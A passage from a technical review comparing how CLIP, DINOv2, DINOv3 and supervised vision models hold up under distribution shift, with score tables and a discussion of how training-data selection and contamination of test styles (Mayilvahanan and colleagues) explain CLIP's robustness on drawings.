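| More reliance on shape | correlation, plus interventions without captions | good, since it arises without captions |

The theory of Xue and colleagues is the only one of these that predicts a direct benefit from the wording of captions. ImageNet-Captions did not produce robustness, but this does not refute the theory, because Flickr captions seldom describe what an object looks like, as Santurkar and colleagues observed. The theory's mechanisms also could not teach a model about drawings if its training pictures contain hardly any. In *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, deleting every word except class names and prompts made a CLIP model less accurate but hardly less robust, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. The model should have lost more robustness if the other words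 had been a major source of it, although these too were mostly short web captions.

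## From 2022: Released models compared, including self-supervised models trained on web images

The self-supervised models that Miller and colleagues tested fell on the baseline trend, but most were trained on the same images as the supervised models, so comparing them with CLIP also meant comparing very different training sets. From 2022, developers released large self-supervised models that, like CLIP, were trained on web images. These models should stay near the baseline trend if CLIP's robustness depends on text, and rise above it if that robustness depends on the images.

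### How developers chose the pictures

Meta trained SEER, an early large self-supervised model, on about a billion random Instagram pictures. The largest version has 10 billion weights. *Vision Models Are More Robust and Fair When Pretrained on Uncurated Images Without Supervision* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues, 2022) reports that SEER was more robust than supervised models and than models trained on ImageNet. Meta did not select the training images to resemble a benchmark, so such selection cannot explain the result. However, *DINOv3* cites SEER as evidence that self-supervised training at this scale does not necessarily give impressive accuracy.

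DINOv2 learned from far fewer pictures, 142 million, and its developers chose them very differently. They started from existing research datasets and searched a large pool of web pictures for similar ones. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, list what the collection contains:

| Part of DINOv2's training set | Images |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k, the full ImageNet with about 22,000 classes | 14.2 million |
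| web pictures similar to those in ImageNet-22k | 56.8 million |
| web pictures similar to the 1.28 million standard ImageNet training images | 41.0 million |
| pictures from, or similar to, datasets of birds, cars, food, streets, landmarks and other subjects | about 30 million |

By these counts, the dataset has four web pictures for every image in ImageNet-22k and 32 for every image in the standard ImageNet training set. About 112 million of its 142 million pictures, or 79%, come from ImageNet or resemble it.

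DINOv3's developers selected training images from 17 billion Instagram pictures in two ways. First, they grouped the pictures by their DINOv2 vectors at five levels, from 200 million small clusters to 25,000 large ones, and sampled evenly across the clusters. This gave 1.7 billion pictures, less dominated by common subjects than the original pool. Second, they retrieved 28.5 million pictures that resemble those in chosen research datasets. They also added ImageNet, ImageNet-22k and a set of street scenes.

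Retrieved pictures make up less than 2% of this collection, but ImageNet was used in training far more than its size suggests. One training step in ten used a batch taken only from the 1.28 million standard ImageNet images. With 4,096 images per batch and a million steps in the main phase, DINOv3 processed each of these images about 320 times. The original DINO, which trained only on ImageNet, processed each image 300 times.

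### What likeness to ImageNet does to a robustness claim

DINOv2's developers did not use ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A or ObjectNet to guide retrieval, so they did not search for pictures that resemble those tests. The retrieval still affects how to interpret the scores.

ImageNet is close to in-distribution for DINOv2 and less so for CLIP, so the objection that Shi and colleagues raised against CLIP's scores applies in reverse to DINOv2. Training on data close to ImageNet raises DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy. The baseline then predicts a higher accuracy under shift, which lowers DINOv2's effective robustness.

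The shifted test sets also use ImageNet's classes. DINOv2's training collection was built around ImageNet, so it contains many pictures of those classes, which may also help the model recognise drawings of them. A good score on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore weaker evidence that the model would recognise drawings of things outside ImageNet's list. People chose that list, so DINOv2 benefits from human decisions about classes even though its loss uses no labels.

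*DINOv3* includes an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of retrieval. The developers trained the same 7-billion-weight model on four selections from their pool, for 200,000 steps each, and fitted linear probes on ImageNet:

| How the pictures were chosen | Number | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| at random | 1.7 billion | 84.8 | 70.3 |
| by clustering | 1.7 billion | 85.4 | 72.3 |
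| by likeness to research datasets | 139 million | 86.7 | 70.7 |
| DINOv3's final mixture | 1.7 billion | 87.2 | 72.8 |

Compared with random choice, retrieval raised accuracy by 1.9 points on ImageNet but only 0.4 on ObjectNet, while clustering raised it by 0.6 and 2.0 points. These gains can be roughly checked against the baseline of Crabbé and colleagues, in which ObjectNet accuracy follows ImageNet accuracy with a slope of 0.76. If that slope holds here, the model trained on retrieved pictures would reach 72.7% on ObjectNet, and the one trained on clustered pictures 71.0%. The first model scored two points below its predicted accuracy, and the second 1.3 points above. Retrieval seems to help mainly on the benchmark it imitates, while a broad and balanced choice helps more under shift. However, the retrieved set is also twelve times smaller, and ObjectNet is the only one of the shifted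 ImageNet sets in this experiment.

### DINOv2 and the models before it

The next table shows how the scores of self-supervised models changed when developers trained them on images beyond ImageNet. All scores come from linear probes fitted to ImageNet. *DINOv2* (2023) reports all of them except those for the larger DINOv2 model, which come from *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024). iBOT is a successor to DINO that also predicts hidden parts of an image, and OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP.

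| Model | Training images | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, ViT-H | ImageNet | 34.4 | 21.9 | 10.2 |
| DINO, ViT-B | ImageNet | 37.0 | 25.5 | 23.9 |
| iBOT, ViT-L | ImageNet-22k | 51.0 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| DINOv2, ViT-S | 142 million | 53.7 | 41.2 | 33.5 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L | 142 million | 74.6 | 59.4 | 71.4 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-G | 2 billion, with text | 87.8 | 66.4 | 63.8 |

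The letters after "ViT" give the size of the vision transformer, from S (small) through B, L and H to G (giant). The larger DINOv2 model is about the same size as iBOT but scores 21 points higher on sketches and 30 points higher on ImageNet-A. The two models were trained on different images, but DINOv2's developers also combined the losses of DINO and iBOT and trained the ViT-L to imitate a larger model. The self-supervised DINOv2 came close to the vision-language model OpenCLIP on sketches and passed it on ImageNet-A, but OpenCLIP kept a clear lead on renditions.

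A model can also gain robustness from images it never saw, by learning to reproduce the outputs of a model trained on them, a method called distillation. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* describes Proteus, a set of models distilled from DINOv2 using only ImageNet's training images. The largest Proteus model scored 59.8% on sketches and 73.9% on renditions, against 59.4% and 74.6% for the DINOv2 model of the same size. It was 2.7 points behind DINOv2 on ImageNet-A.

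ImageNet contains very few drawings, so the student must have learned most of this ability from the teacher's outputs for photographs. This qualifies the conclusion that training images determine robustness, since the relevant images here are the ones the teacher was trained on. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CLIP's labels for ImageNet, it did not inherit CLIP's robustness. A class label contains much less information than a teacher's image vector, which may explain the difference, though the architectures also differed.

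### Current scores

*DINOv3*, in the version published in April 2026, compares its largest model with the strongest released encoders. Two of them, Meta's Perception Encoder and Google's SigLIP 2, were trained on image-text pairs. ViT-22B is a supervised vision transformer with 22 billion weights, trained on JFT, Google's labelled collection of 3 to 4 billion images. The comparison also includes the largest version of DINOv2. Every score is for a linear probe trained on ImageNet.

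| Model | Trained with | Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | text | linear probe | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | text | linear probe | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | linear probe | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
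| DINOv2 | images alone | linear probe | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 |
| ViT-22B | labels | linear probe, slightly different protocol | 89.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | – | 83.8 | 74.3 |

DINOv3 scores within about two points of Perception Encoder on every set and ahead of SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. It also has the lowest error of the three on ImageNet-C's corruptions. The supervised ViT-22B has the highest score on renditions, where training with text once seemed to matter most. Its two-point lead means little because its probe followed a different protocol, but a model trained on enough labelled images can evidently handle drawings.

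ImageNet-R scores vary more within each group than between the groups' best models. EVA-CLIP, a vision-language model with 18 billion weights, scores 85.2%, seven points below Perception Encoder. Franca, a self-supervised model trained on public data, scores 67.6%, although its ImageNet accuracy is 84.8%. Whether a model learned from text is therefore, by itself, a weak predictor of its accuracy on renditions.

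Perception Encoder processed 86 billion image-text samples, counting repeats, while DINOv3 processed about 4 billion images in its main training phase. DINOv3 has 6.7 billion weights, more than three times as many as Perception Encoder, and reaches nearly the same scores without learning from text. This doesn't prove that text makes no difference, because nobody has trained the two methods on the same images at this scale and tested both under shift.

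DINOv3's lead over DINOv2 is largest on ObjectNet, at 12.6 points, and several changes contributed to it. With the same large model and short training schedule, switching from retrieved images to the final mixture added 2.1 points. Training for a million steps instead of 200,000 raised ObjectNet accuracy from 72.8% to 77.6%, but ImageNet accuracy by only one point. At the slope of 0.76 used above, a one-point gain on ImageNet would have brought ObjectNet accuracy to about 74%. Longer training therefore seems to have raised effective robustness, and by more than the choice of images did in the short runs.

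The developers also tested object detection, in which a model must find and name every object in a picture. COCO-O contains pictures of COCO's classes under six kinds of shift. A detector on top of a frozen DINOv3 encoder scored a mean average precision of 65.6 out of 100 on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O. A detector that fine-tuned a variant of Perception Encoder scored 65.3 on COCO and 64.0 on COCO-O. The two were almost equal on COCO, so higher ordinary accuracy does not explain the DINOv3 detector's 2.4-point lead on COCO-O. Leaving the encoder frozen may partly explain it, since fine-tuning can reduce robustness.

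### One pair of models in two orders

DINOv3 with a linear probe is more accurate than OpenAI's original zero-shot CLIP on all five shifted sets. Its lead ranges from 2.2 points on ImageNet-R to 11.3 on ImageNetV2, but CLIP has higher effective robustness.

For DINOv3, with 88.4% on ImageNet, the baseline from Crabbé and colleagues predicts an average accuracy under shift of

$$\beta(0.884) = \mathrm{expit}(0.76 \times 2.031 - 1.49) = 0.513$$

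Its actual average is 81.9%, so its effective robustness is 30.6 points. The table sets this beside the earlier results for CLIP:

| Model | Classifier | ImageNet (%) | Average under shift (%) | Predicted (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | zero-shot | 76.2 | 73.7 | 35.3 | 38.4 |
| DINOv3 | linear probe | 88.4 | 81.9 | 51.3 | 30.6 |
| CLIP | linear probe | 85.4 | 71.8 | 46.3 | 25.5 |

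DINOv3 is 8.2 points more accurate than CLIP, but its effective robustness is 7.8 points lower. Part of this reversal could come from accuracy being capped at 100%, since a model predicted to score 51.3% cannot have an effective robustness above 48.7 points. But CLIP also leads, by 1.64 to 1.46, when the distance from the baseline is measured in logits. The baseline's predictions are probably too low for models as accurate as DINOv3, and correcting them would lower DINOv3's effective robustness further.

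When both encoders use a linear probe (third row), DINOv3 scores higher on both measures, which explains most of the reversal. Zero-shot CLIP has high effective robustness partly because it never trained on ImageNet's labels and so has lower ImageNet accuracy. For classifying sketches, DINOv3 is a better choice than the original CLIP, regardless of which has the higher effective robustness.

The ranking of Perception Encoder and DINOv3 also depends on the measure. Perception Encoder has higher average accuracy under shift (83.0% vs. 81.9%), while DINOv3 has higher effective robustness (30.6 vs. 29.9 points). A different baseline could easily erase DINOv3's 0.7-point lead.

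### CLIP's kind of pictures without the captions

Liu and colleagues had found no difference under mild shifts between CLIP and DINO trained on the same 10 million images. Fan and colleagues made a matched comparison using 2 billion image-text pairs from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of CLIP's data. They trained CLIP models on the pairs, and used DINOv2's method to train self-supervised models, called Web-DINO, on the images alone. Both kinds came in five sizes, from 1 to 7 billion weights.

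Their main test was question answering. They connected each frozen encoder to the same language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and trained the combination to follow instructions about images. They then averaged its scores over 16 sets of questions on topics such as general knowledge, spatial relations, charts and text in pictures. The table gives results after each model had processed 2 billion images.

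| Weights in the encoder | Web-DINO, questions | CLIP, questions | Web-DINO, ImageNet linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 84.7 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 | 85.2 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 85.7 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 85.8 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | 86.0 |

CLIP does better at small sizes but hardly improves beyond 2 billion weights, while Web-DINO improves with each increase in size and overtakes it at 5 billion. After processing 8 billion images, the largest Web-DINO scored 55.2 on the questions and 86.5% on ImageNet. This improvement with size depended on varied training images. When Fan and colleagues trained the same method on ImageNet, scores on the questions stayed at about 46 whether the encoder had 1 billion or 5 billion weights.

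They also changed the mix of training images. Web-DINO with 2 billion weights scored 26.8 on questions about charts and text in images, far below CLIP's 36.1. Training it only on the 1.3% of images that contain charts, tables or documents, with the same number of images processed, raised its score to 40.4. Choosing suitable training images therefore more than made up for the lack of captions on these questions.

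Web-DINO learned without captions, but text still helped determine which pictures it learned from. MetaCLIP follows CLIP's collection procedure, which selects pictures by their accompanying text. To find the charts, Fan and colleagues queried a small multimodal language model about each picture.

The largest matched comparison of the two methods includes almost no tests of distribution shift. Besides the questions, its benchmarks are ImageNet, a set for labelling the regions of a scene, and a set for estimating depth. It includes no sketches, renditions or other shifted versions of ImageNet, so it does not settle the question about robustness.

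*DINOv3* fills part of this gap with scores for the largest Web-DINO model. OpenAI's original CLIP with a linear probe, as listed by Wortsman and colleagues, has almost the same ImageNet accuracy:

| Linear probe on | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-DINO, 7 billion weights | 85.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
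| OpenAI's CLIP, about 0.3 billion weights | 85.4 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.4 | 75.3 | 66.2 | 71.8 |

CLIP and Web-DINO have practically equal averages under shift, which fits the view that web pictures account for most of CLIP's robustness once both models have a classifier trained on ImageNet. However, CLIP leads by 8.6 points on renditions, and Web-DINO leads by 6.6 on sketches. Web-DINO also has more than twenty times as many weights, and the two probes come from different laboratories and use different image resolutions. The CLIP models that Fan and colleagues trained on the same 2 billion pairs would make a much better comparison.

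### Broad comparisons that seem to disagree

Three broad comparisons from 2023 seem to differ on which kind of training is best. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) compared released supervised, self-supervised and vision-language encoders in more than 1,500 training runs, on tasks including classification, object detection and generalisation under shift. Supervised convolutional networks trained on large labelled collections did best on most tasks, but self-supervised encoders were highly competitive when architecture and amount of training data were similar.

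Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, first released in 2023, looked closely at four models of nearly equal size:

| Model | Training images | Classifier | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised vision transformer | ImageNet-21k | fine-tuned on ImageNet | 85.5 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt | ImageNet-21k | fine-tuned on ImageNet | 85.5 |
| CLIP vision transformer | LAION, 400 million pairs | zero-shot | 67.0 |
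| CLIP ConvNeXt | LAION, 400 million pairs | zero-shot | 66.3 |

ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and ImageNet-21k is another name for the full ImageNet. The supervised models were more accurate on most of the robustness sets, including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, but the CLIP models did better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that the supervised models did well because all these sets use ImageNet's classes, on which their developers had fine-tuned them. The transformer and the ConvNeXt had similar average scores within each kind of training, so architecture mattered little here.

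The same study also favours CLIP on another measure. ImageNet-X adds notes to ImageNet's pictures about 16 factors, such as unusual pose, texture or lighting. For each factor, Vishniakov and colleagues compute

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \mathrm{acc}(\text{factor})}{1 - \mathrm{acc}(\text{overall})}$$

A ratio of 2 means that a model's error rate on pictures with that factor is twice its error rate on ImageNet as a whole. CLIP models had lower ratios, which Vishniakov and colleagues attribute mainly to more diverse training data. But the ratio favours models with high overall error rates. The supervised transformer misclassifies 14.5% of pictures overall and the CLIP transformer 33%. If they misclassified 29% and 49.5% of pictures with unusual texture, their ratios would be 2.0 and 1.5, so CLIP would have the better ratio despite making far more mistakes.

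Vishniakov and colleagues left out self-supervised models, which had behaved much like supervised ones in early tests. They suspect the two behaved alike because the self-supervised models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels. The study therefore doesn't show how a self-supervised encoder such as DINOv2 behaves with its weights frozen.

In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2023) compared 83 CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers. The CLIP models were more robust to changes in most of the ten visual factors tested, but object pose was one exception. The source of the training data had a large effect on the results. Their 2024 extension, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, found that CLIP tends to rely on shape, but less so after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

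Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test set. Smaller CLIP models tend to beat supervised models of similar size on drawings and lose to them on photographs close to ImageNet. They will therefore score higher than the supervised models on an average over ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but lower on an average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. Tests of separate factors, such as pose and texture, group the images in yet another way.

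The choice of classifier also affects these comparisons. Vishniakov and colleagues compared fine-tuned supervised models with zero-shot CLIP, so the supervised models began more than 18 points ahead on ImageNet. That advantage carries over to shifted sets that resemble ImageNet. Radford and colleagues instead compared CLIP with a supervised model that matched its ImageNet accuracy, and CLIP was more accurate on every shifted set. The results are compatible because Vishniakov and colleagues measured which of two similarly sized models makes fewer mistakes, while Radford and colleagues measured which loses less accuracy from the same starting point.

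Model size can change the scores more than the kind of training does. DINOv2's ViT-L scores 5 points higher than its small model on ImageNet (86.3% against 81.2%), but 19 points higher on sketches and 37 points higher on ImageNet-A. The models in the study by Vishniakov and colleagues have fewer than 90 million weights, while the largest in the DINOv3 comparison have billions, so a ranking at one size may not hold at the other. The ranking of CLIP and Web-DINO on the questions about images also changed with model size.

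Supervised models also differ in how much labelled data they learn from. The ones that scored below CLIP on renditions were trained on ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million labelled images. ViT-22B, trained on the 4 billion labelled images in JFT, scores 94.3% on the same test set, above every vision-language model in the DINOv3 comparison. CLIP's advantage on drawings in the smaller study is therefore over models trained on ImageNet's photographs, and does not extend to supervised training in general.

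## From 2023: Whether CLIP had already seen the test styles in training

ImageNet contains few drawings, so a model trained on it has seen few pictures like those in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. CLIP's training images came from the web, where clip art, cartoons and colouring pages are common. CLIP may do well on sketches because it was trained on many of them. Fang and colleagues had found that the choice of training images matters most for CLIP's robustness, but they did not say which property of the images was responsible.

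Sample contamination means that the training data include duplicates or near-duplicates of test images, such as a copy, perhaps cropped or resized, of a pencil sketch of a lighthouse. A model may then have memorised the answer. Domain contamination means that the training data include other images in a style or setting that the test treats as unseen, such as pencil sketches of churches and windmills without a copy of the lighthouse. The model still has to recognise the lighthouse, but it has already trained on drawings, so the test no longer measures how well it handles a new style.

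### Duplicates and near neighbours

Because CLIP's training images are not public, researchers have studied these questions on LAION. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) began *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by counting near-duplicates. They used a released CLIP model's image encoder to turn each picture into a vector, and counted two pictures as near-duplicates if their vectors were less than 0.05 apart.

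| Test set | Images | With a near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set | With a near-duplicate in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 10 | 24 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

About 3% of the test sketches have a near-duplicate in LAION. The CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was 49% accurate on sketches. Even if it recognised all the duplicated sketches only because of the copies, they would account for about 3 of those 49 points, so near-duplicates alone can't explain much of its accuracy.

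Pictures can also be close without being copies. For a test image $t$ and a training collection $D$, Mayilvahanan and colleagues define the nearest-neighbour similarity

$$s_D(t) = \max_{x \in D}\, s(t,x)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the two image vectors. CLIP's accuracy rose with this number. It recognised 35% of the test sketches whose nearest neighbour in LAION had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a similarity close to 1.

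This correlation could arise simply because a typical drawing of a cat is both common on the web and easy to recognise. To test this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed 50, 100 or 150 million images from LAION and trained new CLIP models on the rest. Removing the images nearest to the test set lowered accuracy much faster than removing random ones, while removing the most distant images did little harm. Training on 100 million images chosen for their closeness to all six test sets gave the same average accuracy (50.7%) as training on a collection twice as large.

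### Removing what ImageNet does not have

Removing 50 million images takes away much more than the close relatives of the test sketches. For a more precise test, Mayilvahanan and colleagues made LAION as dissimilar to the test images as ImageNet is:

1. They removed duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million images and hardly changed CLIP's accuracy. They then added ImageNet's training images, each with a caption of the form "a photo of a" plus the class name.
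2. For each test image $t$, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set. Its similarity, $s_{\text{ImageNet}}(t)$, served as the cut-off for that test image.
3. They deleted every LAION image $x$ with $s(t,x) > s_{\text{ImageNet}}(t)$ for any test image $t$.
4. They trained a CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images and tested it zero-shot.

In a made-up case, the test image is a sketch of a dog. The most similar ImageNet picture is a photograph of a dog on a white background, and its similarity to the sketch is 0.60.

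| LAION image | Similarity to the test sketch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the same sketch, cropped | 0.98 | deleted |
| another sketch of a dog | 0.80 | deleted |
| a photograph of a dog on grass | 0.50 | kept |
| a sketch of a giraffe | 0.45 | kept |

The giraffe would probably survive the comparison with the other test sketches too, because giraffes are not among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The next table shows the accuracy of the new models. All of them are CLIP models with the same small vision transformer.

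| Images removed for their likeness to | Number removed | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no test set | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

Removing 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. The rule removed fewer than 400,000 images for each of the four test sets of photographs, and accuracy hardly changed.

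According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, the baseline trend for models trained on ImageNet predicts about 14% on sketches for a model with 68.3% on ImageNet. The effective robustness on sketches before and after the removal was therefore roughly

$$50.2 - 14 = 36.2 \text{ points}, \qquad 44.8 - 14 = 30.8 \text{ points}$$

About 85% of the effective robustness remained. This result doesn't depend much on the exact position of the line, since even a ResNet-101 with 77.2% accuracy on ImageNet recognised only 27.6% of the sketches. Adding ImageNet's pictures to the training data also made little difference, as the drop in accuracy on sketches was the same 5.4 points without them (from 48.6% to 43.2%).

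A CLIP model measured the similarity between images and might have missed some kinds of likeness. A larger CLIP encoder gave similar results, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 between the two sets of nearest-neighbour similarities, but both encoders could miss the same kinds of likeness.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity between training and test images does not explain most of CLIP's performance, and that CLIP learns more general features from a large and varied collection. They also pointed out that if a test image is a sketch of a dog, their rule deletes sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of other things. The experiment therefore dealt with sample contamination but not domain contamination. After the removal, LAION still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to a test sketch was at least 90% of the cut-off, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet.

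### A classifier for photographs and renditions

Removing a whole style requires a way to recognise it, and in 2023 the team doubted that anyone could draw a clear enough boundary. For example, it is unclear whether a tattoo, or a photograph of a mug with a cartoon on it, should count as a drawing. A year later, all five of them and two new colleagues tried to draw one between photographs and renditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) revised the earlier conclusion.

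They classified pictures by texture. A picture counts as natural if it keeps fine texture, as photographs and high-quality computer renderings do, and as a rendition if its textures are flat or simplified. Pictures with elements of both or neither, such as one of a tattoo with much of the hand visible, count as ambiguous. One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by this rule, plus 1,000 from each of twelve test sets. Two others relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93% of them.

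With 13,000 of these labels, they trained several classifiers based on a CLIP image encoder and kept the best one for photographs and the best one for renditions. They set a strict confidence threshold for each, so that 98% of the images it accepted in a check set were correct. At these thresholds, the photograph classifier accepted only 41% of the photographs in the check set, and the rendition classifier accepted only 35% of the renditions. The table shows the results with the strict thresholds, which give a lower bound for each kind, and with ordinary ones.

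| Collection | Images | Renditions, strict (%) | Renditions, ordinary (%) | Photographs, ordinary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's training set | 1.3 million | 0.4 | 1.2 | 89.2 |
| LAION without duplicates | 200 million | 7.9 | 13.9 | 60.7 |
| LAION after the removal for all six test sets | 187 million | 6.4 | 11.8 | 63.0 |

By the strict count, LAION contains about 16 million renditions and ImageNet about 5,000. Sketches are therefore new to a model trained on ImageNet but not to one trained on the web, as suspected. The 2023 removal left most of the renditions in place, which may be why it reduced accuracy so little.

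The same classifiers produced two training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million photographs and LAION-Rendition with 16 million renditions. LAION-Natural may contain some drawings, because on a second check set only 95% of the images accepted as photographs were photographs.

The test sets also needed cleaning. In hand-labelled samples of 1,000 images each, ImageNet-R had 22 photographs and 119 ambiguous images, and even ImageNet-Sketch had 49 photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept only images that the classifiers assigned to the right kind with high confidence, which left 15,847 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images and 34,564 of ImageNet-Sketch's 50,889. They filtered DomainNet the same way. It has about 600,000 pictures in 345 classes and six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles.

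### Training on photographs alone

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on LAION-Natural and on other selections of 57 million LAION images. The table gives average accuracy over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training images (57 million each) | Photographs, cleaned (%) | Renditions, original (%) | Renditions, cleaned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
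| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 22.0 | 17.8 |
| a random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 40.7 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.5 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 41.5 | 42.1 |

CLIP trained without renditions recognised fewer than half as many cleaned renditions as the model trained on a random sample. It was slightly better on photographs, so general weakness doesn't explain the gap. Replacing 16 million training photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 24 points and lowered accuracy on photographs by about one point.

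Cleaning the test sets lowered the photograph-only model's score on renditions from 22.0% to 17.8%, while the random-sample model lost only one point. The original test sets contain some ordinary photographs, which a model can recognise without being able to handle drawings.

The ratio between the accuracy of models trained only on photographs and that of models trained on random samples stayed similar for training sets of 4 to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues take this as a sign that the result will hold for larger training sets. It is at least evidence that the accuracy gap doesn't close quickly as the number of photographs grows.

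They also plotted effective robustness, with ResNets trained on ImageNet as the baseline. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the models trained on LAION-Natural had much less effective robustness than the other CLIP models and came close to the baseline. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, all the CLIP models had about the same effective robustness, whether or not their training data included renditions.

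So domain contamination explains a large part of CLIP's advantage on renditions, but drawings in its training data can't explain its advantage on difficult photographs. Those test sets may be contaminated too, since web photographs presumably include many objects at odd angles or in cluttered rooms. Testing this would require a classifier for unusual viewpoints or backgrounds, which are harder to define than a drawing style.

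The two sets of experiments are consistent because they removed different images from the training data. Deleting images very similar to the test sketches lowered accuracy on sketches by about a tenth, and deleting all recognisable renditions lowered accuracy on renditions by more than half. CLIP needs to have seen drawings in training, but they don't have to closely resemble the ones in the test. Training on captions with CLIP's usual loss did not give the photograph-only models the robustness to drawings that made CLIP famous.

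### Mixing photographs and renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition to vary the share of renditions, in one series of experiments while keeping the total number of images fixed. The ratio that gave the best overall accuracy was about the same for all the sizes they tested, but the paper reports it inconsistently. The text gives a ratio of renditions to photographs between 1:3 and 1:1, while the caption of the corresponding plot gives 1:1 to 3:1, so the two ranges overlap only at 1:1.

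In another series, they kept the set of photographs fixed and added more and more renditions. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests. Models evidently learn something from photographs that they can use for drawings, such as what a lighthouse looks like, and a modest number of drawings then lets them apply it. But a few renditions raised accuracy on drawings more than a much larger number of extra photographs did.

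This is encouraging for anyone training a model for use on drawings, because a minority of drawings in the training data is enough. It also means that removing most of the renditions from a collection, as the 2023 experiment may have done for some subjects, is a poor test of how a model would do if trained without any.

### One model size and one pair of styles

All the CLIP models in the study use the same small vision transformer, ViT-B/32, and the experiments cover only the boundary between photographs and renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same result for other styles and settings, but expect some of these to be hard to define well enough for a classifier. From 2024, other researchers avoided this difficulty by testing models on distortions designed to be absent from web data.

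LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition may differ in subject as well as style, because people photograph some things more than they draw them, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not balance the objects shown in the two datasets. This probably isn't the main cause of the drop, because the model trained on LAION-Natural did well on photographs of the same kinds of object. The ambiguous images are a bigger unknown. They make up between a quarter and two thirds of LAION, depending on the thresholds, and the model trained on LAION-Natural saw hardly any of them. Some combine photographic and drawn elements, which may make them especially useful for learning how the two relate.

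The study trained no self-supervised or supervised model on LAION-Natural, which is its biggest gap for comparing the three kinds of training. Its researchers argue from the work of Fang and colleagues that other losses would give similar results. That is plausible, but Fang and colleagues trained on much smaller collections with few drawings. Domain contamination could equally affect DINOv3, which learned from Instagram pictures, and supervised models trained on Google's JFT collection, so their high scores on ImageNet-R can't show that they cope with an unseen style. Testing whether captions help a model more than other training does when the drawings are new to it would require training a DINO model and a label-trained model on the same 57 million photographs.

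### Photographs of dogs and sketches of cats

Compositional generalisation is the ability to recognise a class in a style when the training data included both, but never together. For example, a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, but sketches only of cats, would need it to recognise a sketch of a dog. Recognising sketches after training on none at all is domain generalisation. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested both in CLIP models that they trained from scratch.

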